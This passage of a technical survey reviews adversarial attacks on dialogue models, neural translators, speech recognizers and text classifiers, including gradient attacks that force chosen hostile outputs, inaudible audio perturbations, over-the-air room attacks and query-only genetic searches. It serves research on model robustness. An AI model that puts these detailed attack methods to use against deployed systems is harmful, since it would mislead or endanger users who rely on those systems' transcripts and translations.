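He and Glass provide good evidence for the first reason. They listed 500 random sequences of common words and found no input that produced any of them. They also wrote 1,000 malicious replies, such as "i will kill you". Under greedy decoding, gibbs-enum triggered none of these from the models they had trained on Ubuntu help or on polite telephone conversations. Models trained on film dialogue, which contains many insults, produced 3% to 6.6% of the list. Since gibbs-enum also misses reachable targets, its failure to find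 a trigger does not prove that none exists. But in a small artificial task, He and Glass tested every possible input and so could show that none triggered a malicious output from that model.

Many dialogue systems sample their words at random instead of always taking the most probable one. He and Glass therefore also tested whether some input that looks like ordinary user text gives a malicious reply at least the average probability per word that the model gives to real replies. The Ubuntu models had such an input for about 49% of the list. A reply can pass this test and still be very unlikely. The threshold for one of the models was an average log-probability of −3.95 per word, so "I will kill you", which takes five choices including the end-of-sequence token, could pass with a total probability of e^(−19.75), or about 3 in a billion. When every word had to reach the threshold, about 10%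 of the list passed. The study's threat model also differs from Seq2Sick's, because the triggering input need not resemble any particular original.

A large output space makes it harder to force a model to produce a specific sentence, but it also contains far more wrong outputs. Seq2Sick could always cause some change and usually changed every position in the output. The size of the output space therefore gives no protection against an attacker who only wants a bad translation.

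The protection against whole-sentence attacks also seems to depend on the input being text. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked Seamless and Canary, two recent speech translation systems with an encoder and a token-by-token decoder. Their white-box attack adds noise to a recording to minimise the cross-entropy (negative log-probability) of every word in a chosen sentence, in up to four output languages at once. They targeted five hostile sentences, including "Shame on you" and "Are you insane?", and the attack was effective for every output language they tried.

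Liu and colleagues counted an output as a success if it was close enough in meaning to the target, which is easier than forcing the exact words. They also adapted the target to the model by translating it back and forth through several languages and keeping the wording that came back most often, which turned "Are you insane?" into "Are you crazy?". This fits Cheng and colleagues' remark that some sentences are harder to produce than others. But a speech translator's output space is as large as a text translator's, so its size alone cannot prevent such attacks.

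### Can people see the changes?

The second reason, discreteness, depends on what people notice as well as on the model. It holds for most word replacements but not for look-alike characters, which a computer treats as different letters even when they look the same on screen. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) gives an example in which a single Cyrillic letter in the word "silicon" made a summarizer drop a news item's lead sentence, which contained the main finding. One example can't establish a success rate, but it shows that a discrete change can be invisible. Even a visible change can go unnoticed in an automatic system if nobody looks at the input.

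In 2017 Facebook's translation system rendered an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" because it confused two words that differ by one character. The mistake led to a wrongful arrest. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, by Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), who had also worked on HotFlip, starts from this case. Nobody had attacked the system, but an attacker could look for such confusions on purpose.

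"On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation" attacked models that translate French, German and Czech into English. These models build a representation of each word from its characters and pass it to recurrent networks. The attack used HotFlip's gradient estimate to rank possible edits, which could replace, insert or delete a character or swap two neighbouring ones. The attack allowed an edit only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary, so that it could not succeed by turning one real word into another. The estimate tracked the true increase in loss fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.61.

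Besides trying to degrade translations in general, Ebrahimi and colleagues tried to remove one word from a translation or replace it with a word they chose. To remove a word, the attack raises the loss on that word and ignores the rest of the output. To replace it, the attack lowers the loss on the new word. An attack counted as successful only if it also left most of the translation intact, as measured by BLEU against the original translation. In one German sentence, changing "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" turned the English "therapist" into "psychopath".

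How much the gradients helped depended on the attacker's goal. When the attacker changed every word and any drop in translation quality counted as success, random edits did nearly as well. Replacing one character per word cut the French system's BLEU score to 4.27 with gradients and 6.98 without, against 37.54 on clean text with beam search. In German, random swaps did slightly more damage than gradient-chosen ones. But removing a chosen word from a translation from French took an average of 1.9 character changes with gradients and 7.7 with random edits. Replacing a word was harder than removing one. Attacks succeeded less than a tenth as often when the new word was the model's hundredth choice at that position as when it was the second choice.

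Ebrahimi and colleagues then trained the translation models on altered text. Under a gradient attack that edits every word at once, the French system's score rose from 5.36 to 31.94, with almost no loss on clean text. But training and testing used the same quick attack, and the retrained HotFlip classifier had remained vulnerable to a slower beam search. The French system also scored only 7.78 on text with randomly scrambled letters until they added such text to the training.

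Cheng and colleagues' two reasons do not establish that sequence-to-sequence models are more robust than image classifiers in general. They attacked no image classifiers and relied on published results for the comparison. The size of an attack is measured in changed words for text and in pixel distance for images, so it is unclear what "more robust" would mean across the two tasks. There is good evidence for their narrower claim that, with text input, it is hard to force a particular long output and most word changes are visible.

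### Stronger attacks on newer translators

Even the success rates behind that claim depended on Seq2Sick. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues, 2023) compared it with a new attack on the same Transformer translation models, using 1,000 English sentences for each language pair. The keyword was either the French or German word for "war", or the model's 2nd, 10th or 100th choice at the position where that word came closest to being the top choice. The table gives the share of sentences in which each attack made the keyword appear.

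| Keyword | French, Seq2Sick | French, new attack | German, Seq2Sick | German, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "war" | 86.68% | 99.29% | 27.41% | 83.84% |
| 2nd choice | 69.26% | 76.13% | 68.66% | 78.60% |
| 10th choice | 63.93% | 80.84% | 61.71% | 75.25% |
| 100th choice | 61.87% | 85.50% | 62.58% | 80.83% |

On the same translation model, Seq2Sick failed to force the word "Krieg" into about 73% of the German translations, while the newer attack failed on about 16%.

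Sadrizadeh and colleagues changed several things. At every iteration, their attack picks the output position where the keyword is closest to being the model's top prediction and minimises the cross-entropy there. It measures word similarity with embeddings from a language model, which reflect meaning better than the translation model's own. If projecting the embeddings to the nearest real words gives a sentence the attack has already tried, it discards the projection and keeps updating the embeddings until they map to a new sentence. Small gradient steps can then add up, whereas a search that projects every time may keep returning to the same sentence. If the attack fails, it starts over with a weaker penalty on dissimilar words.

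That last step may explain why its French success rate rises from 76.13% for the second choice to 85.50% for the hundredth, while the altered sentences become less similar to the originals. Ebrahimi and colleagues saw the opposite trend, but they required the rest of the translation to stay intact, whereas here the keyword only has to appear.

Sometimes the keyword belongs in the output. In the published example, the keyword is "programme", and the attack turns the French for "rescue plan" into the French for "rescue programme", which is hardly a mistranslation. Wu, Liu and colleagues measured a related problem in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024) by rerunning Seq2Sick on an English-Chinese Transformer. The attack succeeded on 59.17% of sentences, but in 44.22% of these successes it had added an English equivalent of the keyword to the source,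 so the keyword belonged in the translation. That leaves genuine errors in about a third of all sentences.

Wu and colleagues proposed a task that rules this out. The attacker chooses a source word and changes other words until the output contains none of the chosen word's dictionary translations. On an LSTM translator, replacing 30% of the tokens at random succeeded in 14.85% of cases, an adapted Seq2Sick in 57.68%, and a new gradient attack in 82.82%. The new attack assigns a probability to every possible replacement at every position, adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent, and samples up to 100 candidate sentences from them. The gap between random and gradient-guided changes is much wider here than in Ebrahimi and colleagues' tests of general damage, which again suggests that gradients help most when the attacker has a specific goal.

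*TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) aims to damage the translation in general. The attack lowers the probability of the correct translation, with penalties for changing the meaning and for unnatural English. It succeeds if the BLEU score falls to less than half its original value. Against the Marian translation models, it succeeded on 69% to 74% of sentences, depending on the language, compared with 27% to 36% for a version of Seq2Sick adapted to this goal. In one sentence about states enlisting drivers for an experiment, replacing "Oregon" with "Quebec" made the French translation omit that the place was "the most eager".

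Sentences altered using Marian's gradients also worked as attacks on mBART50, a larger multilingual translation model. They succeeded on 63% to 70% of sentences when the attacker used a few dozen queries to decide when to stop. A direct gradient attack on mBART50 changed fewer tokens but succeeded on only 58% to 63%. An attacker with full access to a model can therefore do worse than one who uses another model's gradients, so a white-box success rate is not an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve.

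The BLEU criterion has a weakness. The reference translation still contains "Oregon", so even a perfect translation of the altered sentence would lose points. To address this, Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, counted only the damage to the output that exceeded the damage to the input. For their gradient attack on English-Russian translation, the excess was 0.13 on a scale of character overlap from 0 to 1, and zero on a measure of similarity in meaning. They concluded that modern translation models are only slightly vulnerable.

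The comparison is fair, but the conclusion is too strong. Crude random edits, such as scrambling letters, produced a larger excess than the gradient attack on both measures. If random changes do better than an attack that uses the model's gradients, the attack is probably a poor search. The figures are also averages, and a model can do well on average while small changes ruin some of its translations.

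Recent work also uses such attacks for training. *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) fine-tunes a speech translator on adversarial text, which is much easier to generate than adversarial speech. *AdvSumm* (2025) trains summarizers against gradient perturbations of the encoder's output. Because this output is continuous, the attack needs no real words, but as with perturbed word embeddings, the result may not correspond to any text. Training may therefore prepare the summarizer for encoder outputs that no text can produce, yet leave it vulnerable to sentences an attacker could type.

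## Gradient attacks on speech recognition

Gradient attacks suit audio better than text because the attacker does not have to map the result to the nearest real words. Even so, an early attempt to make a neural speech recognizer output a chosen sentence had little success.

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, set out to raise a recognizer's word error rate. This is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions in a transcript, divided by the number of words in the reference. Because the rate is based on a count, it moves in jumps and has no useful gradient. Houdini is a smooth loss that takes its place:

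loss = P(s(y) − s(ŷ) < γ) × WER(ŷ, y)

Here s(y) is the model's score for the correct transcript, s(ŷ) is its score for the transcript it predicts, and γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. As s(ŷ) rises further above s(y), the first factor approaches 1 and the loss approaches the word error rate.

Cisse and colleagues attacked a recognizer with two convolutional layers followed by seven LSTM layers that read the recording in both directions. They tested it on 2,620 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Under the tightest limit on changes to the audio, their Houdini attack raised the word error rate from 12% to 46.5%, while an attack on the model's ordinary training loss raised it to 20%. In a listening test, about 100 people could tell 53.73% of the altered recordings from the originals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

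In those attacks, any wrong transcript counted as a success. When Cisse and colleagues aimed for a specific transcript, the output moved towards that target only if the target sounded like the original words. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", they aimed for "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". With less similar targets, the transcript was wrong but not necessarily close to the target. They concluded that targeted attacks seemed "much more challenging" against speech recognition than against the image systems they had also attacked.

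The loss may also have contributed. Its gradient contains the factor exp(−d²/2), where d is the gap between the scores of the target and the current prediction. This factor is 0.61 for a gap of 1 but about 0.000004 for a gap of 5, so a target that sounds very different may start with almost no gradient. Rescaling the gradient would help unless the computer had already rounded it to zero.

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech output whatever phrase they chose. This recognizer uses LSTMs and was trained with the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which Carlini and Wagner also used for their attack.

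### From frames to a phrase

A transcript lists the letters of a sentence but not when the speaker pronounced each one. Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006) showed in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* how to train a recurrent network without these timings. DeepSpeech uses this method on 50 short stretches of sound, or frames, per second. For each frame, the network assigns a probability to each of 28 tokens: the letters a to z, the space, and a blank that stands for no letter.

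An alignment assigns one token to every frame. To reduce an alignment to a phrase, one first merges repeated tokens and then deletes the blanks. With the blank written as an underscore, the steps are

a a b _ _ b → a b _ b → a b b.

The blanks between the two b's keep them apart. Without the blanks, "a a b b b b" would reduce to "a b". *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains that a blank between the two l's separates "hello" from "helo".

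The probability of an alignment is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the probability of a phrase is the sum over all alignments that reduce to it. Take an invented network with three tokens and three frames:

| Token | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| blank | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Five alignments reduce to "ab": "a a b" (0.126), "a b b" (0.126), "_ a b" (0.036), "a _ b" (0.168) and "a b _" (0.063). Their probabilities add up to 0.519, which is the probability of the phrase. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, here 0.66. A real recording would have far too many alignments to list. Hannun calculates that a 50-letter text with no double letters has about 10^40 alignments over 100 frames. A computer can still find the sum quickly by merging all partial alignments that have reached the same point in the text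 at the same frame.

Engineers train the network by calculating how the loss changes with the weights. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, replace the true transcript with a chosen phrase, and calculate how the loss changes with the sound. The loss is defined for any phrase short enough to fit into the frames, however improbable. In the example, "ba" has a probability of 0.025 and a loss of 3.69. Moving 0.01 of probability from b to a in the last frame would raise the phrase's probability to 0.0266, so the gradient already points towards the target. The attacker also doesn't need to choose when each letter occurs, because the sum covers every possible timing.

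The recognizer produces a transcript by searching for a probable phrase. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token in each frame and reduces the result, but Graves and colleagues note that this may miss the most probable phrase. Suppose two frames each give the blank a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding outputs an empty phrase, whose only alignment has a probability of 0.36, although the three alignments that reduce to "a" have a total probability of 0.64. Beam search for CTC usually avoids this mistake because it keeps several candidate phrases and adds up the probabilities of each phrase's alignments.

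### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the target exactly. DeepSpeech converts the audio samples into a mel-frequency cepstrum, a summary of the frequencies in each frame, before its recurrent layers process them. Earlier researchers had found it difficult to optimise a sound through this conversion, and had built hidden voice commands one frame at a time. Carlini and Wagner differentiated through the whole calculation, from the raw samples to the CTC loss, and adjusted all the samples of a recording together.

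They measured the size of a change δ to a recording x in decibels, by comparing the loudest sample of each:

distortion = 20 log10(max |δ| / max |x|).

If the recording peaks at 10,000 and the added noise at 282, the distortion is −31 dB. Each further drop of 20 dB makes the noise's peak ten times smaller. Because the formula depends only on peaks, noise at −31 dB may still be louder than the recording during a pause, where a listener could notice it.

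The attacker wants the smallest distortion that produces the target phrase t. Gradient descent cannot handle the condition "the transcript equals t" directly, because the transcript changes in jumps. It also tends to oscillate when it tries to lower the peak itself. Carlini and Wagner therefore minimised

‖δ‖² + c · CTC(x + δ, t), with distortion ≤ τ.

The first term keeps the overall noise small, the second makes the target phrase more probable, and c sets the balance between them. The bound τ starts large. Each time the search finds a working example, the attack lowers τ and continues from there, until it can find no more. The attacker keeps the quietest example found so far.

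Carlini and Wagner tested this on the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' speech, with ten randomly chosen wrong transcripts for each. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, with a mean distortion of −31 dB, which they compare to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. For 95% of the examples, the distortion was between −15 dB, where the added noise peaks at 18% of the recording's peak, and −45 dB, where it peaks at about 0.6%. Each extra character in the target transcript added about 0.1 dB of distortion. Generating one example took around an hour on a single graphics card.

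This overturned the judgement of Cisse and colleagues, since the targets no longer had to resemble what the speaker had said. The two teams used different recordings and networks, so the results do not show which change in method mattered most. But they do show that a CTC recognizer built on LSTMs offers no general protection against targeted attacks, and that Houdini's failures were poor evidence of such protection.

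Carlini and Wagner could not produce a chosen transcript with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step. The CTC loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off well above the point where the transcript would match the target. The frequency conversion and the many LSTM steps make the loss too nonlinear for one step to reach a chosen sentence, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples by the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. The single step could still cause some transcription error, but it needed more noise than the iterative attack.

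### A quieter attack for greedy decoding

An attack that minimizes the CTC loss adds some noise it doesn't need. If the target is "ABCD" and the recognizer already outputs "ABCX", only the last letter has to change, but the loss also falls as the "A" becomes clearer. Carlini and Wagner had found in their earlier work on images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), that the choice of loss could change the distortion by a factor of three, and that cross-entropy, the most common choice, did worst.

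Like Seq2Sick's losses, their improved audio loss has a floor, which here takes effect as soon as the target token leads. For a frame whose target token is k, it is

max{ max over j ≠ k of y(j) − y(k), 0 },

where y(j) is the network's score for token j. If the target token scores 0.3 and its best rival 0.5, the loss is 0.2. The formula in the audio paper subtracts the scores in the opposite order, which would penalise success. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* gives the image version with the order that fits the explanation.

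This loss needs a target token for each frame, so the attacker must choose an alignment, and trying them all would take too long. Carlini and Wagner first run the original attack, read off the most probable token in each frame of the resulting example, and fix that alignment. Then they start again from this example and minimise the noise with the new loss. Because some characters are harder to produce than others, they also give each frame its own weight. A single constant c large enough for the hardest character would add unnecessary noise everywhere else.

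On the same 100 recordings, the new loss reduced the mean distortion from −31 to −38 dB, which more than halves the noise's peak amplitude. However, the examples are certain to work only with greedy decoding. The new loss allows the target token to score only slightly higher than the others in each frame, which is enough for greedy decoding. Beam search adds up the probabilities of each phrase's alignments, so another phrase may score higher. The beam search transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original words, but they did not match the target exactly.

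Three more experiments show how much the attacker could demand of DeepSpeech:

- Carlini and Wagner forced it to output 50 characters per second, one for every frame, which is the maximum. This took a mean distortion of −18 dB, so the noise peaked at about an eighth of the recording's peak.
- They made five-second clips of classical music come out as chosen sentences, at −20 dB and with 20,000 iterations instead of 5,000.
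- Hiding speech was easier. With less than −45 dB of distortion, they could make DeepSpeech transcribe any recording as silence.

The last result may also explain why longer recordings were easier to attack. A long recording contains more sounds, and the attacker can silence those that don't fit the target and keep the rest.

These attacks assume that the attacker has the recognizer's weights and can feed it the altered file directly. The adversarial examples stopped working when Carlini and Wagner played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a microphone. The added noise was also easier to hear than the decibel figures suggest.

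### Hiding noise under the speech

A limit on the largest sample of the added noise treats a pause and a loud vowel alike, but people hear noise very differently in the two. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) replaced the limit with a model of hearing based on frequency masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible.

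The method divides the recording into short overlapping windows, measures the power at each frequency in each one, and picks out the peaks loud enough to hide other sounds. Each peak raises the threshold of hearing at nearby frequencies, and the effect spreads further towards higher frequencies than towards lower ones. In Qin and colleagues' formulas, the loudest component of a window has a level of 96 dB, and an 80 dB peak at 1,000 Hz hides sounds of up to about 72 dB at its own frequency, 59 dB at around 1,170 Hz, and 45 dB at around 850 Hz. Adding the effects of all the peaks to the ordinary threshold of hearing gives a masking threshold θ(k) for each frequency k.

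The attack minimises

loss(f(x + δ), y) + α · average over k of max{ p(k) − θ(k), 0 },

where y is the target sentence and p(k) is the level of the added noise at frequency k. Noise below the threshold costs nothing, so it can be powerful wherever the speech is loud enough to cover it.

Qin and colleagues found this objective hard to minimise from scratch, because a perturbation large enough to fool the recognizer is difficult to push below the masking threshold. They therefore first searched for a small perturbation while shrinking a bound on its largest sample, much as Carlini and Wagner did. They then removed the bound and added the masking term with a small initial weight, α = 0.05. Every 20 iterations, they raised α by a fifth if the attack was working, to make the noise harder to hear. Every 50 iterations, they lowered α by a fifth if the attack was failing, to help the search recover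 the target sentence.

A gradient attack succeeded against Lingvo, a sequence-to-sequence recognizer that was among the best of its time. Lingvo's encoder combines convolutional and LSTM layers, and an LSTM decoder with attention writes the transcript. Unlike a CTC network, where the probabilities in one frame do not depend on the letters chosen for other frames, Lingvo's decoder conditions each token on those before it, so it can learn which words tend to follow one another. Even so, the attack, which used the cross-entropy of the target sentence as its loss, made Lingvo output the exact target for all 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings tested. The targets were transcripts of other recordings, chosen to be about as long as the original sentence. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without any error.

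Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 people online to answer questions on 100 of the recordings, and discarded the answers of three who failed simple checks. Each person wore headphones, could replay the recordings, and answered one of three kinds of question.

| Listeners' answer | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| This recording contains noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
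| These two recordings are identical | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| The original sounds more natural than the altered version | – | 82% | 66% |

In the first row, 23% is not significantly different from 19%, so people who heard one recording on its own did not notice the masked noise. When they could compare it with the original, they picked out the noise 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The word "imperceptible" in the title is therefore too strong, though the victim of an attack would seldom have the original. The same listeners easily heard Carlini and Wagner's noise, which confirms that a small peak does not reliably predict what people notice.

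### Making attacks survive changes in the signal

An example tuned this closely to one calculation tends to fail when any part of the calculation changes. Carlini and Wagner could remove the target transcript by adding random noise too weak to disturb the transcription of ordinary speech. Their remedy, which later attacks have reused, was to include the disturbance in the optimisation. At each step they added fresh random noise before calculating the gradient, so the search favoured changes that worked on average. The resulting examples still worked after random noise was added at −30 dB, but they needed about 10 dB more distortion.

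MP3 compression was harder to handle because its rounding has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner ran the compression when calculating the loss, but calculated the gradient as if compression left the sound unchanged. Individual gradient steps were probably wrong, but the errors averaged out over many steps. The distortion had to be about 15 dB larger for the attack to survive compression.

Even a change in how the computer rounds numbers can break an attack. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack and the psychoacoustic attack on newer recognizers, including a CTC model with a Transformer encoder, a recurrent sequence-to-sequence model and Whisper. They trained each model separately in three number formats, one with 32 bits and two with 16. When the format stayed the same, the attacks produced the exact target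 for at least 92 of 100 English recordings on every model, and for at least 99 on all but one. Switching the format made 7% to 98% of the attacks fail, depending on the model and the formats. The recurrent model trained in one of the 16-bit formats was at the upper end. An attack counted as failed if at least one word was wrong, and much of the target sentence often remained.

Switching formats at random barely changes the transcripts of ordinary speech on most models, but attackers can overcome this defence. When Pizarro and colleagues optimised the noise for all three formats at once, every attack succeeded again. On German recordings and three versions of the CTC model, this made the noise only 1 to 2.4 dB louder relative to the speech. Adding a detector based on the model's uncertainty strengthened the defence. Attackers could still evade the combination, but on one version of the model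 they had to make the noise about as loud as the speech.

A room changes the signal much more. The microphone picks up the sound from the loudspeaker and its echoes from the walls, each with its own delay and loudness. If a sound x has a single echo that returns after two samples at half strength, the microphone records x(t) + 0.5x(t − 2). A delayed copy of the perturbation then overlaps the perturbation and spoils its pattern. In general, the recorded sound is the convolution of x with the room's impulse response r, the sequence of echoes that a single click would produce.

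Qin and colleagues calculated impulse responses with a room simulator, which takes the room's dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and the reverberation time. They assumed that the attacker does not know the room but knows the range of rooms it might come from. The attack minimises

average over rooms r of loss(f(r ∗ (x + δ)), y), with max |δ| < ε,

where ∗ stands for convolution. In practice it draws a new random room at every gradient step. The search first looks for a small perturbation that works in a single random room. It then raises the limit ε by 300 or 400, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 32,768, and continues until the perturbation works in ten randomly drawn rooms at once. A final stage adds the masking term.

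They used 100 recordings, building the attacks with 1,000 simulated rooms and testing them in another 100 from the same distribution. The first percentage column gives the share of transcripts that matched the original sentence (for unaltered speech) or the target sentence (for attacks).

| Recording, played in simulated rooms | Exact transcripts | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 31.37% | 15.42% |
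| Masked attack, no rooms in the optimisation | 0% | – |
| Room attack, limit raised by 300 | 62.96% | 14.45% |
| Room attack, limit raised by 400 | 64.64% | 13.83% |
| Room attack with masking | 49.65% | 22.98% |

Carlini and Wagner's examples also scored 0% in these rooms. When the attack was optimised over simulated rooms, Lingvo produced the attacker's sentence about twice as often as it correctly transcribed unaltered speech under the same conditions. Masking worked for only 81% of the room attacks, and the rest stopped working in the simulated rooms. If the 49.65% covers only that 81%, the success rate over all the recordings is closer to 40%.

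The noise in these examples was easier to hear. When asked about single recordings, listeners noticed noise in 6% of the unaltered ones, all of the room attacks without masking and 83% of those with it. Qin and colleagues therefore built some examples that most people miss and others that often work in an echoing room, but few that do both.

The test rooms were simulated and came from the same distribution as those used to build the attack. The simulator modeled echoes but not the distortion of a loudspeaker and microphone or other sounds in the room. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their examples did not fully work when played over the air, and that a practical attack would have to solve this. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) adapts Carlini and Wagner's method to a portable loudspeaker and a laptop's built-in microphone.

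## Search attacks that only query the model

Companies that sell speech recognition or translation rarely publish their models' weights, so an outsider cannot calculate gradients through them. The outsider can still send an input, look at the output, change the input and try again. If the model returns a probability for every label, the attacker can tell that a change helped even when the label stayed the same, but a label or transcript alone usually doesn't show such partial progress.

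### A genetic algorithm on one sentence

A genetic algorithm is a common way to search without gradients. It keeps many altered copies of an input and repeatedly combines the better ones. In an invented example, an attacker wants a classifier to label "a dull film with poor acting" as positive. The classifier labels it negative and gives "positive" a probability of 0.10.

In this example, the attacker first creates a population of four altered copies of the input, each with one word replaced by a near-synonym. A copy's fitness is the probability the model assigns to "positive", which takes one query to measure.

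| Copy | Text | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a slow film with poor acting | 0.24 | 30% |
| B | a dull film with weak acting | 0.30 | 37.5% |
| C | a dull movie with poor acting | 0.14 | 17.5% |
| D | a dull film with poor performances | 0.12 | 15% |

No copy has reached 0.5, so the algorithm creates a new generation. It keeps the best copy, B, and fills the other places with children. For each child, it picks two parents at random, with chances proportional to their fitness. B's chance of being picked in each draw is 0.30 divided by the total of 0.80.

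Suppose the algorithm selects A and B. Crossover takes each word of the child from either parent with equal probability. A and B differ in two places, so the child is equally likely to be A, B, the original sentence or "a slow film with weak acting". Suppose it is the last, with a fitness of 0.42. Mutation then replaces one more word. If replacing "film" with "movie" gives 0.45 and replacing it with "picture" gives 0.53, the algorithm chooses "picture". The label is now positive, so the attack stops. If no copy had succeeded, the algorithm would have bred another generation, up to a set limit.

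### Synonyms against an LSTM

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) applied this algorithm to film reviews. The mutation step picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions. It looks up the eight nearest words in an embedding space adjusted to bring synonyms together, and discards any too far away. From the rest, it keeps the four that best fit the context according to a language model, then queries the classifier to choose among them. With 60 copies and 20 generations, one attack can take around 5,000 queries.

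The target was an LSTM that averaged its outputs over all steps and classified 90% of test reviews correctly. The attack could change up to 20% of the words in a review. It succeeded on 97% of 1,000 test reviews that the model had classified correctly, and changed 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, it changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The model's prediction changed from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 59.8% confidence.

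Alzantot and colleagues also tried a greedy search, which applies the mutation step repeatedly to a single copy. With the same model, synonyms and limit, it succeeded on only 52% of reviews and changed 19% of the words. Crossover may explain part of the difference. A child can inherit the original word from one parent where the other has a replacement, so the search can undo changes that do not help.

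Twenty volunteers then read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. There was no such figure for unaltered reviews, so some of the remaining 7.7% may be ordinary disagreement. The volunteers also rated how similar the two versions of a review were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call this difference small, but the average is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

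They also retrained the LSTM with 1,000 altered reviews added to its training data. It learned to classify those almost perfectly but was no harder to attack.

Success rates vary widely between genetic attacks. In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020) attacked three LSTM classifiers and succeeded on an average of 36.45% of IMDB reviews, compared with 97% for the earlier attack on the same collection. The two studies used different networks and different rules for changing words, and either difference could explain the gap.

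Both attacks used the model's output probabilities, which many public services do not provide. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, assumed that the attacker sees only the top label. Their population-based search therefore cannot use a probability as its fitness, and instead favours replacements that keep the altered text close in meaning to the original. Across five models and seven datasets, they report higher success rates than earlier attacks, with fewer words changed.

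### Spoken commands

A genetic algorithm can also attack audio models, with mutations that add noise instead of substituting synonyms. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a model that recognizes one-second recordings of single words such as "yes", "no" and "stop". They changed only some of the 16-bit samples in a recording, and only the lower eight bits of those. This can shift a sample by at most 255, less than 1% of the loudest possible value.

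The researchers tried to turn each of 500 recordings into each of the nine other command words, making 4,500 attacks. Within 500 generations, 87% succeeded. Twenty-three listeners labelled 1,500 of the successful recordings. They heard the original word in 89% of cases, the attacker's word in 0.6% and something else in 9.4%.

The model is a small convolutional network with no recurrent layers, and it outputs one label from a short list. The result is therefore not evidence about recurrent networks or about recognizers that output whole sentences.

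Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm partly because they believed there was no efficient way to calculate gradients through the conversion from sound to frequencies. Carlini and Wagner calculated such gradients in the same year, in their attack on DeepSpeech.

### DeepSpeech without its gradients

Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, extended the genetic attack to DeepSpeech, which is recurrent and can output any phrase. They measured fitness by the CTC loss of the target phrase. Mutation adds noise above 7,000 Hz, where people hear less well. The probability p of changing each sample varies from one generation to the next:

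p(new) = α · p(old) + β / |current best score − previous best score|.

When the score stalls, the denominator shrinks and p rises. Several mutations can then build up before selection removes them, which helps the search escape a dead end.

Random noise becomes inefficient near the end, when only a few samples still need to change. Once the transcript is within two character edits of the target, the attack therefore switches to estimating gradients. It changes one sample by a small amount δ, queries the model again, and calculates

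(loss after the change − loss before) / δ.

If raising a sample by 10 lowers the loss from 12.00 to 11.97, the estimated derivative is −0.003. A five-second recording has 80,000 samples, so estimating the full gradient would take 80,000 queries. An attacker with the weights can compute all these derivatives in a single backward pass. Taori and colleagues estimated derivatives for only 100 randomly chosen samples per generation, which is one in 800 for a recording of this length.

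They used the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, as Carlini and Wagner had done, and also set DeepSpeech to greedy decoding.

| | Carlini and Wagner | Taori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights and gradients | Logits for every frame |
| Targets | Ten wrong transcripts per recording | One random two-word phrase per recording |
| Exact target reached | 100% | 35% |
| Correlation with the original sound | Over 99.9% | 94.6% |

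The query attack did worse even though its targets were short. It also added more noise. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, a correlation of 0.946 corresponds to noise with about 12% of the speech's power, and a correlation of 0.999 to about 0.2%.

The 65% of attacks that failed do not show that DeepSpeech was robust on those recordings. Carlini and Wagner's attack had never failed on them, so quiet changes that produce a two-word phrase almost certainly exist. The failure rate reflects how much harder such changes are to find without gradients, within 3,000 generations.

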